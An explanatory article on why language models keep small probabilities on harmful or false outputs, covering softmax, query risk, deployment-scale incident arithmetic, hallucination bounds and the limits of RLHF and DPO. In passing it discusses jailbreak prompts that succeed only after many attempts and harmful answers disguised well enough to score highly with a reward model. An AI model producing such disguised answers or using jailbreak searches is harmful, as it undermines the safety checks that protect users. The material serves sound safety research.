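# Residual probability on unwanted language model outputs and rare harms at deployment scale

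## What is residual probability on unwanted outputs?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT write their answers by drawing from those probabilities. Some possible answers are unwanted by developers, such as false statements, abuse, and working instructions for a weapon. Residual probability is the probability that a trained model still gives to such outputs. It is tiny on most prompts, but developers care about it because a popular assistant answers billions of messages a day, and at that volume even tiny probabilities lead to some unwanted outputs.

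*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes how unwanted outputs become rare. A freshly trained model often produces undesirable text, and developers then use further training and guardrails to move that text into the low-probability tail of the model's output distribution.

### How a model picks a word

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The vocabulary is a fixed list, typically tens of thousands of tokens long. At each step the network computes a score for every token on the list, known as a logit. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, so a function named the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

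P(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work an example with a vocabulary of only four words. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Since the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, even a token with a terrible score keeps some probability. Statisticians would say that the whole vocabulary lies in the model's support, the set of outputs with a probability above zero.

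The program then chooses a token. Under sampling, it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. Under argmax decoding, or greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the output depends only on the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers rarely use argmax decoding with large models because it produces generic and repetitive text. Most answers that people read therefore involve some chance.

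A setting called temperature controls how concentrated the probabilities are. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely word and a high one spreads it more evenly. The probabilities for the textbook's four words are as follows.

| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
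| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.000016 | 0.00000004 |

Jurafsky and Martin print the last two entries of the bottom row as zero, which is correct to two decimal places. Before rounding, "your" has a probability of about 16 in a million and "that" has a probability of about 4 in a hundred million. A program that samples often enough will eventually draw such tokens unless a decoding rule excludes them.

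### From tokens to whole responses

A response is a chain of these draws, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and everything written so far:

P(response | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(x_T | prompt, x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the response. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in ten billion overall. Nearly every long response a model gives is very improbable, including the harmless ones, so the probability of one exact harmful text is a poor measure of risk. Risk depends on the total probability of all the responses that would count as harmful, and the same dangerous instructions can be worded in an enormous number of ways.

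That sum can be much larger than any of its terms. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time and opens with "Sure" the other 0.1%, and that 90% of the answers opening with "Sure" go on to give the instructions. Each of these harmful answers is extremely unlikely on its own, but their total probability is 0.0009, or about one in 1,100. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with both the probability of a single text and the total probability of many. They could compute the probability of one fixed harmful text in a single pass through the network. The probability that a random answer contains useful instructions is closer to what they wanted to know, but measuring it by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute.

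### Query risk

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give this sum a name. The query risk of a prompt is the probability that one sampled response to it is harmful:

query risk(c) = Σₓ P(x | c) · h(x, c)

where c is the prompt, the sum runs over all possible responses x, and h equals 1 if the response counts as harmful and 0 if it does not. Jones and colleagues use the term elicitation probability for the same idea, applied to any behaviour of interest. The prompt c is everything the network reads before it starts to answer. In a commercial product that includes the developer's standing instructions and the earlier conversation as well as the latest question, so the same question can carry a different query risk in two different apps.

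The function h is the judge, a classifier or another language model that labels each response. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. A different judge or threshold gives a different query risk. Results in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) suggest how much the choice of judge matters. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, and used language models to label every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers they both labelled. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed at least once over the 20 runs was 32% under one judge and 27.3% under the other.

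Query risk also depends on the temperature, but it doesn't always rise with it. The models Larsen tested changed their verdicts more often at higher temperatures, but they complied least often at 1.0, the highest setting tested. Larsen tentatively suggests that sampling at higher temperatures produces less coherent text, some of which doesn't address the request at all. An incoherent answer is also a kind of failure, but a judge of harmfulness usually won't flag it.

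### Unusual prompts and unlucky draws

An average query risk of one in a million can arise in different ways. Perhaps 999,999 of every million prompts never produce harm and the remaining one produces it every time. This failure is in the tail over prompts, or prompt tail. Alternatively, every prompt might carry the same one-in-a-million risk, so that even an ordinary question yields a harmful answer in about one of every million samples. That failure is in the tail over outputs for one prompt, or output tail.

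In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a randomly generated input would make a small model produce one particular token. They used argmax decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. The tokens they chose came up for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on more than four billion random inputs from each of eight input distributions. They worry that a prompt almost nobody would type by accident can become common once someone finds it, and people who write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, search for such prompts.

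Angell and colleagues instead hold the prompt fixed and study the spread of answers to it. They argue that most safety evaluations neglect this spread because they sample only one or a few answers to each of a wide variety of prompts.

A developer who receives a report of a bad prompt can reproduce the failure, study it and train against it, but an attacker can reuse the prompt just as easily. An unlucky draw from an ordinary prompt is much harder to investigate, because repeating the prompt will almost certainly produce a normal answer. Testers who use argmax decoding can find a bad prompt if they happen to try it, but they will miss the unlucky draw however many prompts they try.

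Most real prompts fall between these extremes. In Larsen's data, requests for copyrighted text drew full compliance 45.9% of the time and frequently got different verdicts from one run to the next, whereas the models handled requests about self-harm almost identically every time. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, and only 15 concerned self-harm. The two tails also overlap, because a small change of phrasing can make a rare unwanted output fairly common. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change its query risk by several orders of magnitude.

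Jones and colleagues distinguish two measures. The first is the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, which measures how common routinely failing prompts are. The second is the chance that at least one harmful answer appears when the model answers each of n prompts once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is particularly dangerous, because small probabilities add up across many prompts.

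### One in a million, 2.5 billion times a day

In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) put ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Suppose that some unwanted behaviour has a probability of one in a million per message. The expected number of occurrences per day is then

2,500,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2,500,

or roughly one every 35 seconds. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the same two numbers to explain why such small probabilities deserve attention. The one in a million is an assumption for the sake of the example and does not describe any particular model. The message count is real but probably too low by now. OpenAI reported over half a billion users when it published the figure, and in July 2026 CTV News reported that the company had passed one billion across all its products.

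The expected number of incidents equals the number of queries multiplied by the average risk per query, so it doesn't depend on how that risk is spread across prompts. At 2.5 billion queries a day, we should expect 2,500 incidents a day whether one prompt in a million always fails or every prompt fails one time in a million.

A test of ordinary size would probably miss this behaviour. If developers sampled 1,000 messages from the same traffic, they would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Jones and colleagues, gives the example of a jailbreak that fails in thousands of test attempts but works after about a million real-world attempts.

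### Why one refusal proves little

If a prompt's query risk is q, a tester who asks once will get an acceptable answer with probability 1 − q. A prompt that produces harm one time in five therefore passes a single test 80% of the time. A prompt with a query risk of 1% would pass 100 tests in a row more than a third of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

Argmax decoding removes the randomness from sampling but leaves the model's probability on harmful outputs unchanged. If a model gives a refusal 60% of the probability and a harmful answer 40%, and the two differ at the first token, argmax decoding will produce the refusal every time. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce the harmful answer 40% of the time. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully under argmax decoding, but 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 draws.

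Larsen's results suggest that the problem also affects everyday testing, which uses far fewer than 10,000 answers per prompt. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one verdict over 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 90.3% of the time. Testing with a single answer can overstate risk as well as understate it, since a harmful answer may come from a prompt that the model nearly always refuses. The same problem applies to any model that samples its answers, but the percentages may not hold for the largest systems, because all four models tested had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

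### Wrong tokens, harmful responses and harm to people

Improbable tokens are usually harmless. If the model had continued "So long and thanks for" with "that", the sentence would only have been odd. Dorman and colleagues, for instance, tested their methods on a model that writes children's stories, and one of the rare events they looked for was a story that is very hard to read. The chance of an error also grows with the length of the response. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, about 5% of 500-token answers would contain at least one wrong token. How much this matters depends on which token is wrong. An error in a drug dose could be dangerous in a way that a poorly chosen adjective is not.

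Query risk concerns harmful responses, and whether a response is harmful depends on the text as a whole. A set of weapon instructions is harmful even if every token in it is quite probable given the tokens before it.

A response harms a person only if someone reads it and, usually, believes it or acts on it. Many harmful responses go to testers or to people who ignore them, or contain instructions that do not work. A judge that looks only for malicious content could also miss a confidently stated wrong dose that injures someone. The 2,500 in the example is therefore a count of responses and cannot be read as a count of victims.

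People use the word "incident" for different things. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential danger. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a wider working definition that includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. The expected number of incidents, calculated as the number of queries multiplied by the average risk per query, fits neither definition exactly, because it counts every response that a judge would label harmful, whatever the reader then did with it.

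## Why does cross-entropy training leave probability on wrong outputs?

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, the stage in which the network learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. At each position, a formula called the cross-entropy loss scores the prediction against the token that actually came next:

loss = −log P(actual next token | preceding text)

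Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which is measured in nats when the formula uses natural logarithms. The loss is 0.69 nats if the network gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it gave that token 0.01. The formula does not include the probabilities of the other tokens. They affect the loss only because all the probabilities must sum to one, so giving more probability to other tokens leaves less for the actual token.

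### What a small leak costs

Suppose that some tokens can follow a given text and others never do. A model gives the impossible tokens a total probability of ε (epsilon) and divides the rest among the possible tokens in exactly the right proportions. Every possible token then has 1 − ε times its ideal probability, and the average loss rises by

extra loss = −log(1 − ε) ≈ ε

when ε is small. A leak of one in a thousand costs about 0.001 nats, and a leak of one in a million costs about 0.000001. The cost is the same whether one impossible token holds the whole leak or 50,000 tokens share it.

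Giving too little probability to a token that occurs can raise the loss far more than leaving a little on one that doesn't. If the model gave the token that occurs a probability of one in a million, the loss at that position is 13.8 nats. At one in a billion it is 20.7, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020), in *Sparse Text Generation*, point out that giving zero probability to even one word that occurs makes a model's perplexity infinite. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss and the usual measure of how well a model predicts text.

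Suppose a token follows a certain phrase once in 10,000 times. If a model reduces the token's probability from that correct value to one in a billion, the other tokens gain a little probability, which lowers the average loss by about 0.0001 nats. But the higher loss when the token does appear adds 0.00115 nats to the average, more than eleven times the reduction. A model therefore achieves a lower cross-entropy loss by keeping some probability on anything that might occur.

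Training is also slow to remove probability from a token that never occurs. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

loss = −u_c + log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where u_c is the logit of the token that came next. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives the gradient, which determines how far one training step moves that logit:

- for the token that came next, P(token) − 1
- for every other token i, P(token i)

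Cross-entropy training pushes down a wrong token's logit in proportion to the token's probability. At 10% the push is 0.1, and at one in a million it is 0.000001. In a simplified case with one right token, one wrong token and logits that training adjusts directly, the wrong token's probability shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Reaching one in a million therefore takes about a thousand times as many steps as reaching one in a thousand. Real networks share their parameters across all contexts, so a wrong token's logit can also rise or fall because of what the network learns from other contexts. This changes the exact rate, but the push still weakens as the token's probability falls.

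The leftover probability comes from the softmax and the logarithmic loss, and neural networks can be trained without either. Martins and colleagues trained language models that replaced the softmax with entmax, which can give tokens a probability of exactly zero. Its loss reaches zero once the right token's score exceeds every other score by a fixed margin. With the softmax, which was the standard choice, no finite logits bring the loss to zero.

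### Hedging against unseen text

Minimising the average cross-entropy amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution of text, P*, to the model's distribution, P:

KL(P* ‖ P) = Σₓ P*(x) · log( P*(x) / P(x) )

Each term is weighted by P*(x), so an output that never occurs in real text adds nothing to the sum, however much probability the model gives it. This direction of the divergence is called forward KL. If the two distributions were swapped, the divergence would be infinite whenever the model gave any probability to an impossible output. Pretraining can't use the swapped version directly because that would require knowing the true probability of the model's outputs, and developers only have samples of real text.

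Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe two ways for a model to achieve low divergence on new text. It can determine exactly which words are impossible in each context, which is difficult because language is complex, or it can hedge by placing a little probability on every word. They suggest that hedging may be common because many models go through their training data only once, so each update uses text that is new to the model.

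They turn this into a simple model of a language model, in which the network's distribution is a mixture:

P(x | context) = λ · P*(x | context) + (1 − λ) · Q(x | context)

Here Q is a smoothing distribution that is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. If λ never falls below a floor λ̄, and Q never exceeds the uniform probability by more than a fraction δ, then a token that is impossible under P* has a probability of at most (1 + δ)(1 − λ̄)/|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a floor of 0.8 (the paper's example) and a δ of 0.1, the limit is about four in a million per token. All the impossible tokens together could still hold around 20% of the probability, but that is the worst case the assumptions allow and is little guide to what a typical model does. Truncation rules are meant to remove the Q part by cutting off the least likely tokens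 during sampling.

The mixture is an idealisation. Hewitt and colleagues also assume less smoothing in contexts where many words are plausible, and they say this is probably their most tenuous assumption.

An earlier experiment gives the general picture some support. The true distribution of English is unknown, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, built an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute exactly. They trained a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 1.5 million sentences and treated its output as the language. They then trained other models on samples of that output and compared these models' probabilities with the true ones. One model recovered the true probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly after about five passes through the data. The models gave too little probability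 to new sentences from the same language, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences.

The missing probability had gone to malformed text. When LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted and replaced tokens in sentences, the model gave the heavily damaged versions too much probability. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall on good sentences, but it levelled off above zero. The distortion was also milder for languages that spread their probability more widely, which fits the assumption that Hewitt and colleagues were least sure of. The models were small by today's standards, and the artificial language probably had less structure than a real one.

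### Noise, learned harm and confused contexts

Smoothing error explains why nonsense keeps some probability, but it doesn't explain fluent harmful text well. Usable weapon instructions need hundreds of tokens that fit together, which near-uniform noise would almost never produce.

Most of the probability on fluent harmful text probably comes from the P* part of the mixture. The training text contains abuse, conspiracy theories and dangerous instructions, and a model that predicts this text well must assign them some probability. If one in fifty forum replies to some question is abusive, a perfect model of the forum gives abusive replies a probability of 2%. Its KL divergence from the forum is zero, so the 2% does not count as an error in pretraining, and a larger model or more data from the same forum would only bring the estimate closer to 2%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum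 and colleagues, 2025) lists factual errors in the training text among the causes of false outputs, under the label "garbage in, garbage out". Developers rely mostly on later safety training to lower this probability.

Unwanted probability can also come from contexts that a model can't tell apart. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) prove a small result about this for n equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct next step. In the training data, the correct step follows with probability 1 − p, and an easy step available in every context, such as restating a known fact, follows with probability p. A learner that can't distinguish the contexts minimises its loss by giving the easy step probability p and each of the n other steps probability (1 − p)/n.

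With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the correct step should have a probability of 0.7. The confused learner gives it only 0.14 and gives the other 0.56 to steps that are wrong in that context. The easy step, at 0.3, is then the most probable, so argmax decoding always chooses it. Pipis and colleagues used these numbers in an experiment in which small networks had to find a path through a graph with five branches. At the fork, they did no better than chance. Earlier work on the same kind of graph had traced the difficulty to the training process, since the networks were large enough to represent the right answer.

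Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. When it completes "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it can use only the words "out of". Its probabilities for "her mind" and "his mind" are therefore the same in both sentences, and it will be wrong at least half the time. Modern models use far more context, but they could face the same problem with finer distinctions. If a model can't tell a request for a thriller scene from a request for real instructions, it will give both the same mixture of replies.

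Some prompts lack the information needed to determine the desired output, so even the best possible model would leave probability on other outputs. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt resolves. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, but lower for a question with missing background, which a document search might supply, and for creative writing, where some of the uncertainty is a matter of taste that no extra information would remove.

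### A lower bound on false statements

Questions about birthdays are an extreme case of contexts that look alike. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model can't infer it from the name, so if it answers, it has to spread its probability over 365 dates. Kalai and colleagues use cases like this to prove a lower bound on how often a pretrained model will hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods.

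They start by comparing writing a statement with the easier task of judging one. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The judging test consists half of valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half of errors drawn uniformly from E. Any language model can take the test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

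error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the total probability the model assigns to erroneous outputs. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often training text passes the threshold and how often the model's output does.

Suppose the model accepts a fraction f of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have a total probability above f. Suppose the model also rejects valid statements that make up a fraction r of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about the same fraction r of its output must fall below the threshold of 1/|E|. Valid statements below the threshold account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so errors must account for the rest. The total probability of errors is therefore at least f + r, minus corrections for |V|/|E| and imperfect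 calibration. Because errors and valid statements each make up half the test, f + r is twice the misjudgement rate.

The result assumes that the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real data to make more errors. The result is informative only when δ is small. They argue that pretraining makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling the probabilities of all statements above the threshold.

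For facts without any pattern, the bound takes a more concrete form. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The singleton rate is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm yields a model for which

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

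where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Singletons matter because of an old statistical idea of Alan Turing's: the share of items that appear once in a sample estimates the probability that the next item will be new. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up, summarises an earlier version of the result in these terms. A calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the missing mass, which is the total probability of the facts that never appeared in training.

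For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 0.0055. If 20% of the training examples are singletons, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the third term is 0.0146 and the model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, this lower bound drops to about 8%. With 10,000, the third term alone is 0.9, so the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so for large N the bound is nearly as strong as it could be.

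An 18% error rate is far above the one-in-a-million risks that make up most of this subject. It is an average over questions, and the errors will be concentrated on obscure people, since models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. The bound also applies only to calibrated models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it predicts text very badly. Later training can make a chat model more like this program but less calibrated. The bound also doesn't explain dangerous instructions that appear in the training text, because it assumes that the text contains nothing that counts as an error.

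### Does scale shrink the leak?

Researchers can measure smoothing error directly where they know the true probability is exactly zero, as they do for some token sequences. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always cuts a given text the same way. For OLMo2, a family of open models, it always cuts "Hello world" into "Hello" and " world". The sequence "Hello", " wor", "ld" spells the same text but can never occur in the training data. The 1B version, which has about a billion parameters, still gives "ld" a probability of about 5 in 10,000 after "Hello" and " wor".

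In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probability on such invalid tokens adds to a model's loss. They computed the loss of two OLMo2 models as usual, then computed it again with the probability of every invalid next token set to zero.

| Model | Loss (nats per byte) | Loss without invalid tokens | Difference | Share of loss |
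|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 1.056142 | 1.055851 | 0.000291 | 0.028% |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.792348 | 0.792140 | 0.000208 | 0.026% |

The difference is the average of −log(1 − ε), so it roughly equals the probability the model assigns to invalid tokens per byte of text. It was 29% smaller in the 7B model, but total loss was also 25% smaller, so the probability on invalid tokens fell only slightly more than the loss as a whole. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

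A different measurement shows no steady improvement with model size. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, estimated the probability that a whole text from a model contains no invalid sequence, meaning one that could never occur in training. Removing the invalid texts improved the loss by about 1.5 bits per text for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.8 bits for one with 3 billion and 1.4 bits for one with 8 billion. These figures imply that roughly 65%, 43% and 62% of the models' unprompted texts contained an invalid sequence, even though the probability of producing one is tiny at each token.

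Invalid sequences are harmless in themselves because they decode to ordinary text. They also have a precise definition, so Vieira and colleagues could set their probability to exactly zero, but nobody has a comparable definition of harmful text. These measurements capture only smoothing error, so they don't show whether scale reduces the probability of harmful text that a model has learned from its data.

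### From one bad token to a whole response

If each token has probability e of being bad, given that all earlier tokens were fine, then a response of n tokens contains at least one bad token with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Chance of a bad token at each step | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

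Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the argument that this arithmetic means long answers are bound to fail. The argument, which they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, assumes that every token is equally risky and that any error makes the whole answer wrong. They cite research suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and propose that serious errors happen mainly at these key tokens. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a one in 1,000 chance of error, and the other tokens are safe, the answer is correct 91% of the time, compared with 37% if every token carries that risk. Their paper synthesizes other people's results, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured the share of key tokens and the error rates for key and other tokens together on one benchmark.

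The effect of a bad token on the text that follows varies a great deal. Hewitt and colleagues show an older type of model, which predicts each word from the previous four, producing gibberish after one word from the smoothing distribution. The model has no data on the new sequence of words, so it has only the smoothing distribution to draw the next word from. Modern networks generalise better and often continue sensibly after an odd word.

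Models can also repeat an error consistently. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, had an OpenAI model translate long texts into German and looked for words it had written with an invalid token sequence. In 88% of cases, every later occurrence of the word used the same invalid sequence. In 10%, the model returned to the normal sequence for good, and in 2% it alternated between the two. This is strong evidence that such errors are not independent of each other, but they were invisible to readers, and a model might treat a factual or moral error differently.

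Pipis and colleagues found something similar in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. One small model working on a competition problem made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake several times. The more often models repeated a passage, the more confident they became in it.

Errors persist partly because ordinary sampling never revises a token. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) proposes revisiting recent tokens and replacing some of them. A model can also correct itself later in its output, but *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error attributed to someone else and miss the same error in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" removed 89.3% of this blind spot, which suggests that the models were often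 able to correct themselves but didn't.

In Majumdar's theory, how errors accumulate depends on the task. The accumulated error has an upper bound when each token depends mainly on its neighbours, which Majumdar argues is typical of code, but a lower bound when distant tokens depend on each other, as in free-form writing.

For harmful responses, how often the model continues after a slip matters more than how often it slips. In the earlier example of answers that open with "Sure", the opening word accounts for nearly all of the improbability, and the tokens after it can all be quite probable. If only 10% of those answers went on to give the instructions, instead of 90%, the query risk would fall from 0.0009 to 0.0001, even if answers opened with "Sure" just as often.

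## Why does safety training lower this probability without removing it?

Developers usually train a model further in several stages after pretraining to lower the probability of the harmful text it has learned. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals, with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. Developers then collect judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these judgements to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs of answers.

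### The optimum under a KL penalty

A model trained only to maximise reward can drift into degenerate text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it stood when this stage began. For a single prompt, they maximise

Σₓ P(x) · r(x) − β · KL(P ‖ P_ref)

where P(x) is the trained model's probability of response x, r(x) is the reward, P_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

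β · log Z − β · KL(P ‖ P_opt), with P_opt(x) = P_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of P_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all responses. It makes the probabilities add up to one and doesn't depend on P. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is P_opt. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula.

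The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so the optimum has exactly the same support as the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers some prompt harmfully 1% of the time, and every harmful answer scores 10β below every alternative. The odds of a harmful answer become

(0.01 / 0.99) × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in 2.2 million. Training has cut the risk by a factor of roughly 22,000. Each further tenfold cut needs another 2.3β of reward difference, and only an infinite difference would bring the risk to zero.

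However, the KL penalty does very little to preserve this remaining probability. In pretraining, giving zero probability to something that occurs makes the loss infinite. The KL penalty uses the divergence in the other direction, so it stays finite even if the trained model gives zero probability to a response that the reference model sometimes gives. In the example, dropping every harmful answer would lower the objective by only 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ β. The exact optimum keeps the harmful answers, but a model without them would do almost as well. The amount of harmful probability left in a real model therefore depends mainly on the reward model's accuracy and the training algorithm.

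Errors in the reward model have a large effect because the formula exponentiates them. Suppose 1% of the harmful answers in the example, or one in 10,000 of all answers, are disguised well enough to score as highly as a refusal. Their probability at the optimum stays close to one in 10,000, which is more than 200 times the combined probability of all the harmful answers that the reward model scores low. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the reward lost through such errors grows as the errors get larger and as β gets smaller. Weakening the penalty would therefore make the low-scoring harmful answers even rarer but leave the disguised ones about as likely as before.

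Training in practice also falls well short of the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest average reward possible at each level of KL divergence, for a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model and a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter one. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, achieved only a fraction of the possible gain. Drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest score came close to the limit. These results concern average reward, so they don't show how likely harmful outputs remained after training with either algorithm.

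### Behaviour that training never samples

Reinforcement learning has a blind spot for rare behaviour. The algorithm draws responses from the current model, known as rollouts, scores them, and changes the model's parameters in the direction

average over rollouts of (r(x) − b) · ∇ log P(x)

where ∇ log P(x) is the direction that makes response x more likely. The baseline b is often the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. A response that scores below the baseline becomes less likely, but only if the model has produced it. As Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out, successful training makes bad responses rarer and so gives the algorithm fewer and fewer chances to penalise them.

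The following table assumes 100,000 relevant rollouts, meaning rollouts on prompts where the behaviour could occur.

| Probability of the behaviour | Expected occurrences | Chance of never seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Training will probably never directly penalise a behaviour that occurs in one in a million relevant rollouts. Developers would need about three million such rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A large training run may produce far more rollouts than that, but most will be about mathematics, programming and other topics where the behaviour would never come up.

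Training can still make an unsampled response less likely in two indirect ways. Raising the probability of good responses leaves less for all others. The model may also generalise, so that a penalty for one set of weapon instructions lowers the probability of similar instructions that were never sampled. If it learns to refuse a whole category of requests, training on a few harmful answers can lower the probability of many more. But it is hard to predict which unsampled answers generalisation will affect, and those that resemble nothing in the rollouts are the most likely to remain unaffected.

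Zhao and colleagues tested the argument on DistilGPT2, a very small model. They trained it to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward model. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact total probability of continuations containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning cut this probability quickly at first and then barely reduced it further, while a method designed to find bad outputs kept reducing it. The main comparison had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the plateau. However, two-token outputs leave little room for generalisation, and a large model might do better at suppressing outputs it never samples.

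### When preference training moves probability to the wrong place

DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, so it can penalise a bad answer that the model would almost never produce. Its loss for a pair is

−log σ( β · log[P(preferred)/P_ref(preferred)] − β · log[P(rejected)/P_ref(rejected)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on how far the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one. Suppose both start at 10%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss falls, because the preferred answer is now 50 times as likely as the rejected one. Meanwhile the total probability of all other answers has risen from 80% to 94.9%, and the loss doesn't depend on what those answers are.

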